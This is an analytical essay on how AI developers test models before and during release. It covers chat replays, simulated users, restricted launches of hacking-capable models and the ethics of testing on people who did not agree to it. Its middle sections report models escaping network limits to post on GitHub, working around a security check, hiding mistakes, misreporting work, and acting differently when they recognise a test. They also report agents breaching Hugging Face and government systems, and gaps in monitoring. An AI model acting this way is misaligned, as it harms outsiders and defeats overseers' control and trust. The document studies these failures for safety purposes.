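Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. On average, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have less of a given fault, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts this accurate are useful to an auditor with no other data, but they would be a poor basis for approving a release.

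*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail on where the old conversations fail. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting. For six faults connected with multi-step tasks and tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Yet ordinary questions from WildChat were enough to bring out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use, even though the models in the original conversations had never done it.

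Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether a false statement was an honest mistake. Without that reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. More importantly, outsiders can't check the main study, because OpenAI's staff ran it on conversations that nobody else may see.

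### What a replay leaves out

Every replayed conversation comes from someone who used an earlier model, so OpenAI can reduce the risk to its next model's users only because previous users took some risk themselves. A company launching its first chatbot has no conversations to replay. Microsoft had some before Bing's launch in 2023, because people in India had been talking to Sydney for months, and it could in principle have replayed those conversations with the new system.

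Old conversations also contain only the kinds of request the old product could handle. When a developer adds voice, memory or a button for editing strangers' photographs, people will ask for things they could not ask for before. To test how the system responds to these requests, someone has to imagine them or a small group of users has to make them.

The third limit is that the new model writes only one reply. The method can test how it continues a long conversation, but an older model wrote all the previous replies. If the older model replied sensibly, the new one starts from a sensible conversation, so the method can't show how a delusion would grow if the new model fed it a little more with each reply. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That is plausible for average rates, since most conversations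 are probably short, but it is weak evidence about the few that go on for days.

Finally, the grader can evaluate the text but can't observe the person reading it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, points out that a single message reveals little about whether someone's use has become compulsive or has crowded out other relationships. A kind reply to a lonely person may be appropriate at first but become part of a problem after a hundred evenings of conversation. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that, to assess misuse, developers should measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow, which requires experiments with people.

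Deployment simulation can therefore replace the first days of a public release as a way to find faults that are fairly common and visible in one reply, as long as the new model and its uses resemble the old ones. It might well have caught the flattery in HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, because HH flattered almost everyone and a few hundred replays would have contained many examples. But sycophancy is not one of the 20 faults in the study, so the audit would have had to flag flattery as a fault. OpenAI's managers would then have had to give that finding more weight than they gave their own testers' doubts.

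### Simulated users and whole conversations

A developer can test what a replay leaves out by having one AI model play the user and another answer, for as many turns as the developer likes. Anthropic recommended this in a paper of 13 November 2026. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the simulated user reacts to each answer, so the same test can develop differently every time. The model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate answer.

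In Anthropic's example of a romance scam, the user says that a recently widowed relative needs help finding a financially secure partner, then asks a series of questions that each look harmless but together reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". The paper also criticises tests that count refusals, because a model that refuses to talk to a suicidal person gets a good score without helping.

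Grading whole conversations instead of single replies also changes the measured fault rate. Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. If each reply carried that risk independently, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 1.7% chance of containing at least one case. This is only a rough estimate because real faults cluster, but people who have long conversations are more likely to encounter a fault than the rate per reply suggests.

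Invented conversations can also explore situations that no user has yet been in. Anthropic devises settings where a failure would do harm and runs them with Petri, its tool for testing models over many turns. It has argued that these long tests catch behaviour that testing with real users is less likely to reveal. But they don't show how often the behaviour will occur, because the testers chose the situations for their difficulty.

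Surprisingly, the two approaches rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models' answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs. The researchers don't know why. The WildChat test may detect a tendency that also matters in dangerous situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, in which case it is a weaker measure of dangerous faults than its users assume. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. An older OpenAI model used as the judge gave almost the same ranking, but it could share the bias.

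A simulated user is useful only if it behaves like the person it represents. *SimAI* (2026) builds vulnerable users from psychological models and uses them to test GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for failures. Some of the tests use long conversations whose earlier turns are written in advance. Simulation doesn't require a volunteer to go through a crisis. But a simulated user doesn't actually get better or worse, so any decline it shows reflects what the researchers built into it.

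Sometimes the model playing the simulated user refuses to take part. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to play someone whose opinion on anti-ageing treatments might change during a debate. It refused on all 672 turns, and the test software used a fallback instead. A developer that looked only at the final scores might not notice the refusals. The AI models that grade conversations also need checking. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that they may favour long answers, or pass an answer containing harmful information because it also includes a warning.

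### Meta's contractors

People can also stand in for users. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* summarises a *Wired* investigation into a Meta project known internally as Cannes. Hundreds of contractors created accounts with under-18 birth dates, sent the three rival chatbots messages about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. In one round in August 2025, they sent more than 45,000 prompts, many in the voice of a child in crisis. One spreadsheet held over 3,700 prompts, including hundreds about eating disorders and more than 200 about romance and sex, according to ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors, discuss drugs and sex*. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that the work was still under way in April 2026.

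The contractors used the finished products, so they could test whatever protection each company gave to accounts registered to children without exposing any child to a dangerous answer. The test was also large enough to detect fairly rare faults. If the contractors divided the 45,000 prompts equally, each chatbot received 15,000, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 5,000 such prompts.

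But an adult writing from a list may not sound like a frightened 14-year-old. Answers to separate prompts also reveal little about what happens when a child returns to the same chatbot every night for months, and adults can imitate a child's growing attachment much less convincingly than a child's first question.

Meta called the project responsible, industry-standard safety testing and said it had not trained its own models on the replies. The documents *Wired* saw do not show what Meta did with the replies. Character.AI said the tests broke its terms of service, Google said it had not approved them, and OpenAI was looking into the matter. None of the three had known about the project. Unless Meta told them what its contractors had found, they could not use the results to protect the children talking to their chatbots.

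## Limited release and internal testing of the strongest models in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built models so good at breaking into computers that the companies did not release them in the usual way. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it selected, so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but limited its full hacking ability to a small group of testers. It also shelved an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what its own tests found. But withholding a model from the public did not always protect outsiders. During closed tests that year, AI models got into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations that had no part in the testing.

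### Claude Mythos Preview and its selected users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It was a general-purpose model, but within a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale attacks using AI more likely that year.

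These claims come from the company that sells the model, but outsiders can check some of them. The programmers who maintain OpenBSD and two other pieces of software have fixed the flaws that Anthropic described. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short string of characters calculated from its private description of the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the same details in April.

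Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access to Mythos Preview at the launch, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose them because so many people depend on their products, and offered up to $100 million worth of free use. As in Seger and colleagues' drug-discovery example, a small group operates the model and everyone can benefit from the results. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

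In June Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also said that most of the time now went into verifying the flaws, reporting them and repairing the software. Anthropic had partly expected this, since its April plans mentioned sorting reports faster and automating repairs. It then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

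Selected defenders can teach a developer a lot about defence but very little about misuse, because they have no reason to attack anyone or get around the model's restrictions. Anthropic therefore planned to introduce new safeguards with a less dangerous Claude Opus model and improve them there first. But attackers have less to gain from a weaker model, so they may not try very hard to get past the safeguards until those safeguards protect a stronger one.

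The limited release left out most organisations that needed protection. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200, or at most one in a thousand. Few members of the first group came from power, water or healthcare. A hospital had to wait if none of the partners maintained its software. Yet Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. In both cases, the restriction could help only until other developers caught up.

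The American government could also overrule Anthropic on access. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #167* in May that the White House had blocked an expansion of access. The government later used export controls to suspend use of the next version, Mythos 5, and of Claude Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards. According to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on the model could lose access through a decision it had no part in.

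Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. On 6 October it opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply. It also developed the Fable models for wider use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but safeguards block or limit Fable's answers in dangerous areas. Vetted security teams and biologists can use Mythos 5.2, which costs about two thirds less than Mythos Preview did. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' messages for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, which should increase the share of misuse it notices. The danger to everyone else now depends on how well Fable's safeguards work, because a user who gets past them comes closer to having the capabilities meant only for vetted organisations.

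### GPT-6 Astra, released with restrictions

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it first published in 2023. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

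On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had never before placed a model at this level. In tests by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, and began the release two days later. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that business customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, received it first. Paying ChatGPT users and programmers using the API were to follow "in the coming days".

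OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. It also includes forecasts of misbehaviour based on replaying work that OpenAI's staff had given its coding agent. All of this evidence came from closed testing. OpenAI released the model in stages only days apart, so it had little time to learn from the first customers before millions more could use it.

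OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, used separate classifiers to detect misuse, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still could not rely on refusals alone, because attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This overstates the danger, because the attempts would not be independent and the classifiers and account limits might stop one that the model didn't refuse.

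OpenAI also worried that Astra might attack something without being asked. It gave models very difficult tasks and set traps to see whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests. By the exposure formula, even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A model that recognises a trap can also avoid it, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6 Astra as "highly evaluation aware".

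OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Before Astra, OpenAI had argued in its cybersecurity action plan against confining such capabilities to "a small number of selected organizations". It can defend both positions if the group grows quickly. Until then, the model may refuse to help a security engineer at a small company with the work for which it would be most useful.

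The safeguards also affected people who had nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they could flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, especially when an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) had been running for a long time. ChatGPT users might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop. OpenAI accepted more of these errors at launch than it eventually wanted. That is a reasonable choice when the alternative may be a serious attack, though it puts some of the burden of safety on innocent customers.

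### The update that OpenAI shelved

At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The *New York Times* reported that the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, explained that the model was not good enough at staying within its task, getting permission for its actions and telling users what it had done (*OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, UA.News, summarising an article in *Live Science*).

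Of the cases so far, this is the clearest example of a developer finding a fault in a closed test and acting on it before the public encountered it. OpenAI gave up a release while competing closely with Anthropic, whereas in April 2025 it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. But the published explanations include no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how badly GPT-6.1 Astra did or whether OpenAI set the required standard in advance.

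OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying it held back GPT-6.1 partly because of "how it communicates back to the user" about its work. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That seems close to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from being released.

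The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. But OpenAI found that it showed more signs of recognising tests, and that in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may therefore conceal a decline, which is possible but unproven.

### Staff as the first users

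A developer's own staff can use a model for real work before it reaches any customer. OpenAI gave its staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and described the results in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped.

OpenAI once told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The model instead spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that were supposed to keep it off the internet, then published its results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It had found a faster way to train small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six record-setting entries in a public contest have since cited it. This leak did little harm because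 it gave the contestants a useful idea, but closing the post would also have been too late if the model had published private information.

Another time, the model tried to obtain private answers that other systems had submitted to a test. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and openly described what it was doing. OpenAI noted that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the result is not. OpenAI's safeguards had mostly judged one action at a time.

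OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it.
- It let users see more of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all those they missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to shut down every program it could stop on its machine, but the system timed out before running it. That rating makes sense if severity means the damage done, but not if it means the damage the command would have caused had it run.

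OpenAI restored limited access and wrote several weeks later that it had since seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The evidence supports part of that conclusion, because the company's existing tests had missed the behaviour and limiting access to a few people made it easier to notice the problem and stop.

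But nobody outside OpenAI had used the model, so OpenAI found this fault without the public, and iterative deployment is usually used to defend releasing products to the public. The report is even weaker evidence for release because the GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, and the attempt to obtain private answers seems to have happened in one as well. OpenAI's older tests failed mainly because they were too short, and a longer closed test found the behaviour at least once.

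How far this carries over to other products depends on how closely the staff resemble the customers. Programmers at OpenAI give an agent much the same work as programmers elsewhere, so they are likely to run into many of the same faults. They are much less likely to confide in a chatbot for months or use it to advertise a fake medicine. But staff can find many of the faults in coding agents before customers do, and staff know that they are using an unfinished system and are paid to report what goes wrong.

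### Closed tests that reached outsiders

The earlier exposure calculation is based on the assumption that a closed test hurts nobody outside it. That is fair for a chatbot that only writes answers for its testers, but not for an agent that can reach the internet.

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

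In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the attack. If so, the model was more dangerous in the test than in public use. Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards, since they want to know what a model can do without them. They also set very hard tasks and run many copies at once. These practices make a test more informative but also more dangerous if an agent escapes.

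Other organisations have had the same problem. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured. AISI, which tests models for the British government, recorded unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UA.News. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI found that some of its tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended, which led some agents to look for other ways to complete them. Independent testing meant to make AI safer can therefore also expose outsiders to harm.

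Outsiders may also learn of such an incident only months later. On 18 June an OpenAI agent meant to research health spending gained access to an Australian government statistics portal and three other government systems. The portal held only aggregate figures on public health programmes, not individual claims. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face attack, so it may have found some of these incidents only through that review.

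OpenAI has since changed how it reports incidents. On 17 September it disclosed six from the previous year's training and evaluation (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission*, 2026). In some, models had hidden mistakes or uploaded material to the public internet. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been too ad hoc, and it now intends to publish incidents sooner, even before it finishes investigating them. Affected organisations need early notice because they may have to close a security hole or warn their users.

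Testing an agent with live internet access puts outsiders at risk, as testing a car on a public road does. Engineers can give the agent imitation websites and services instead, as OpenAI did in its replays, though they will miss some faults. But when they test whether an agent will attack other people's computers, the safety of those computers should not depend on the agent's choice.

### Training pauses and the restart

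A model can also act on outside systems while the developer is still training it. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 to improve its protections against this.

| What OpenAI paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release, after the Hugging Face attack | After two weeks, with stricter controls |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 28 August |
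| Training and internal use of its most capable models, from about 20 September | 1 October, with internet access blocked |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The safeguards it described favourably in July covered staff use of one model, while agents elsewhere in the company could still do harm.

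The new system monitors all training and testing in which the company's stronger models use tools. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops an agent, about as long as the long-running model took to get past its restrictions and post on GitHub.

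In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, although OpenAI had already tightened its controls. The company stopped training its most capable models and used teams of agents to look for ways out of its test environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and programs depend on. OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's maintainers released a corrected version, which also protected people outside the test.

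Training resumed after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This finding does not rule out that agents could have done so with more effort. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

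## The ethics of testing on people who did not volunteer: Facebook's emotion study and after

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from 689,003 users to see whether their own writing became happier or sadder. When the results came out in 2014, critics were furious that Facebook had not asked the users first. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer replied that people who condemn such tests often accept the same changes when a company makes them for everyone without testing. Both arguments apply to AI developers that try new models on the public.

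### What Facebook hid from the news feed

Facebook's news feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, because friends write more than anyone can read. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two experiments on that selection. The feed left out some posts containing a positive word in one experiment and some containing a negative word in the other. Each time someone opened the feed, a post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. For control groups, the feed left out a similar share of posts at random. Software sorted the posts by counting words, so the researchers did not read them. Users could still find an omitted post on the friend's own page.

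| What the feed left out | Change in positive words users wrote | Change in negative words users wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 |
| Some negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

These effects are very small. About 620,000 of the participants posted that week, writing just under 200 words each on average. The largest effect was therefore roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

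Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects matter on a network of Facebook's size, where even the smallest would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They also mentioned that emotions are important for public health. But if the effect was large enough to matter for public health, the experiment required some care for the people in it. The paper does not mention excluding children or people with depression, or checking afterwards whether anyone felt worse. The study also measured emotion indirectly, since someone who sees fewer cheerful posts may write less cheerfully out of tact.

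Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research". *Forbes* reported in 2014 that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

The journal's editor-in-chief soon added a notice to the study. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014) explained that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics programme did not cover the study because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been "fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

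Researchers had other ways to study the same question. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), including Kramer, found that rain changed the mood of people's Facebook posts and also affected the posts of their friends in cities where it was dry. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed Twitter users for a week without changing what they saw. These methods need more assumptions, because friends in different cities may share other reasons to be gloomy. The randomised experiment gave firmer evidence of cause and effect, but that is a modest gain for experimenting on 689,003 people without their knowledge.

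### Invented people on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a symbol called a delta. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly joined these debates from November 2024 to March 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). They posted 1,783 comments written by AI models (The Decoder, *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*) and counted deltas to measure persuasion.

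In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the identities the AI had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Another model had inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts so that the arguments could be tailored to them.

The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand for harm. They said they had not disclosed the AI because doing so would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics commission had approved a plan to use arguments based on values. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again. The commission formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal and defended publication.

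After a public outcry, the university promised a detailed investigation and the researchers decided not to publish, Engadget reported in *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that Reddit was considering legal action.

The Zurich study was much smaller than Facebook's, but its deception was worse. Facebook hid some real posts, while the Zurich researchers invented people with painful histories and used them to win arguments. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the Zurich study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum's members might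 no longer trust that they were talking to people.

The researchers could not have told every user without spoiling the study, but they could have asked the moderators. The moderators say they would have refused, but expecting a refusal is no excuse for not asking. They also had a good reason to refuse, because the forum exists for human debate.

They could also have studied persuasion elsewhere. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's debates. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an experiment with 50 professional analysts that Anthropic reported in October 2026. The analysts used an AI agent to advise an imaginary farming cooperative and made four choices, each between two reasonable methods. A secret coin toss decided which method the agent would favour, and Anthropic forbade it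 to mislead them. They chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. The experiment provides little evidence about changing political beliefs, but its results affected no real farmers.

### Meyer's argument

Meyer defended part of Facebook's conduct in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw, and nobody knew how this affected them. Friends' good news might make people envious, or friends' bad news might depress them. If either was true, the ordinary feed was already doing harm that only research could reveal. Meyer says people fall for an "A/B illusion" when they see the risks of an experiment but overlook those of the untested practice it examines.

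Suppose a company could give everyone version A or everyone version B, and people would accept either decision. If it gives each version to half of its users, everyone gets a version the company could have given them anyway, and the company learns which is better. It seems inconsistent to condemn the test for lacking users' consent when the company would not have asked for their consent to a full release either.

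Testing a new version on a small share of users first can prevent much of the harm that releasing it to everyone would cause. In the earlier example of a ChatGPT version that made signs of psychosis slightly more common, releasing it to everyone would add 80,000 cases, while testing it on 1.2 million people would add about 120.

Meyer shows only that testing a version on some users is no worse than releasing it untested to everyone, so people can consistently reject both. A version that is too dangerous to release to everyone may also be too dangerous to test on 1% of them, especially when the developer has not yet tried a closed test.

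Her argument also gives the Zurich researchers little help. Their experiment did not replace a larger untested release, because nobody was going to make it normal policy to fill the forum with invented rape victims. A test also reduces harm only if the company measures the harm and acts on the result. OpenAI's A/B test of its most flattering version of GPT-4o measured what users liked, and the good result helped to justify releasing that version to everyone.

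### Do people dislike experiments or what is in them?

Meyer, Patrick Heck and colleagues tested for the inconsistency in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). The studies covered subjects that included healthcare, poverty and the design of automated vehicles. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. The director could print the steps on the doctors' badges, display them on a poster, or randomly assign patients to one of the two methods and then adopt whichever works better. Participants often rated the experiment as less appropriate than either method alone. Better-educated people showed the effect just as strongly.

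Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disagreed in *Critical Condition* (2020). In six studies, they found that people did not rate a corporate experiment as worse than the worst policy in it. Participants found an experiment acceptable when they found every policy in it acceptable, even if the experiment involved deception or a lack of consent.

The disagreement is partly about how to compare support for an experiment with support for the policies it tests. If 20% of people dislike the badges and a different 20% dislike the poster, each policy has 80% support, but 40% of people dislike something in the experiment. A survey could then show lower support for the experiment than for either policy, even if nobody objected to experimenting itself.

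Heck, Meyer and colleagues answered this in 2020 by asking each participant to rate both policies and the experiment. In some scenarios, many people still rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. But Nina Mazar and colleagues concluded in 2023, in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, that the effect did not extend well to other cases. The evidence suggests that some people object to some experiments as such, but it does not establish a general aversion to experiments.

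Developers therefore cannot dismiss criticism of their tests as an irrational dislike of science. Someone angry about the Facebook study may object to a company hiding friends' good news, whether from half of its users or all of them. Surveys cannot show whether that objection is right.

### Van de Poel's conditions

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, starts from the idea that introducing a new technology can be an experiment even if nobody sets up a control group. People have too little experience of the technology to know its risks and benefits, so they find out by using it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes 16 conditions for doing this responsibly, based on principles from medical ethics. Eight of them are easy to apply to the GPT-4o update of April 2025:

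| Condition | How OpenAI's release compared |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Not met: closed tests for sycophancy already existed |
| Monitoring, with attention to privacy | Partly met: OpenAI collected ratings and complaints but did not search for signs of distress |
| Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Mostly met: OpenAI withdrew the update within five days, but restored another flattering version |
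| Deliberate scaling up | Barely met: a small A/B test, then everyone within about a day |
| Informed subjects | Not met: OpenAI did not announce the update in advance |
| Subjects can withdraw | Partly met: users could leave ChatGPT, if they realised that something was wrong |
| Vulnerable people excluded, protected or especially likely to benefit | Not met: they received the same version as everyone else |
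| Harm reversible, or compensation where it is not | Partly met: the rollback stopped further flattery but could not undo harm already done |

A developer could reply that few popular products would pass all 16 conditions, but some of the conditions are easy to meet. For example, OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy and taken two weeks over the release without giving up the product.

Protecting users' privacy can conflict with helping users in distress. To find people who need help, a developer has to search through conversations that many users consider private. Software can look for warning signs and report only totals, as OpenAI eventually did, but then nobody contacts the person who needs help.

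Van de Poel also wants democratically legitimate bodies to approve the experiment, and its subjects to have some influence over it. AI companies have been reluctant to share this power. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed 12 people, nine of them from commercial AI developers, and found that companies' occasional attempts to involve the public gave participants no power to make decisions. Representatives of the public could approve the rules for testing and the circumstances in which a developer must stop, without the public having to vote on every update.

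### Anthropic's customers as "test subjects"

Luke Barnes makes the same charge against a current product in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). He relies mainly on the prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, filed in October before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". It also called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. Barnes concludes that Anthropic's ordinary customers are both part of its sales strategy and subjects "in a massive public health experiment".

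He credits Anthropic with serious work on safety and cites a test of ten chatbots in which only Claude actively tried to dissuade users from planning violent attacks. Many of the injuries he mentions involve other companies' products. His case against Anthropic is therefore mostly that it exposes people to unknown effects, which is more fairly called an uncontrolled release than an experiment. By Meyer's reasoning, a controlled comparison would be better, because people might then learn what the effects are.

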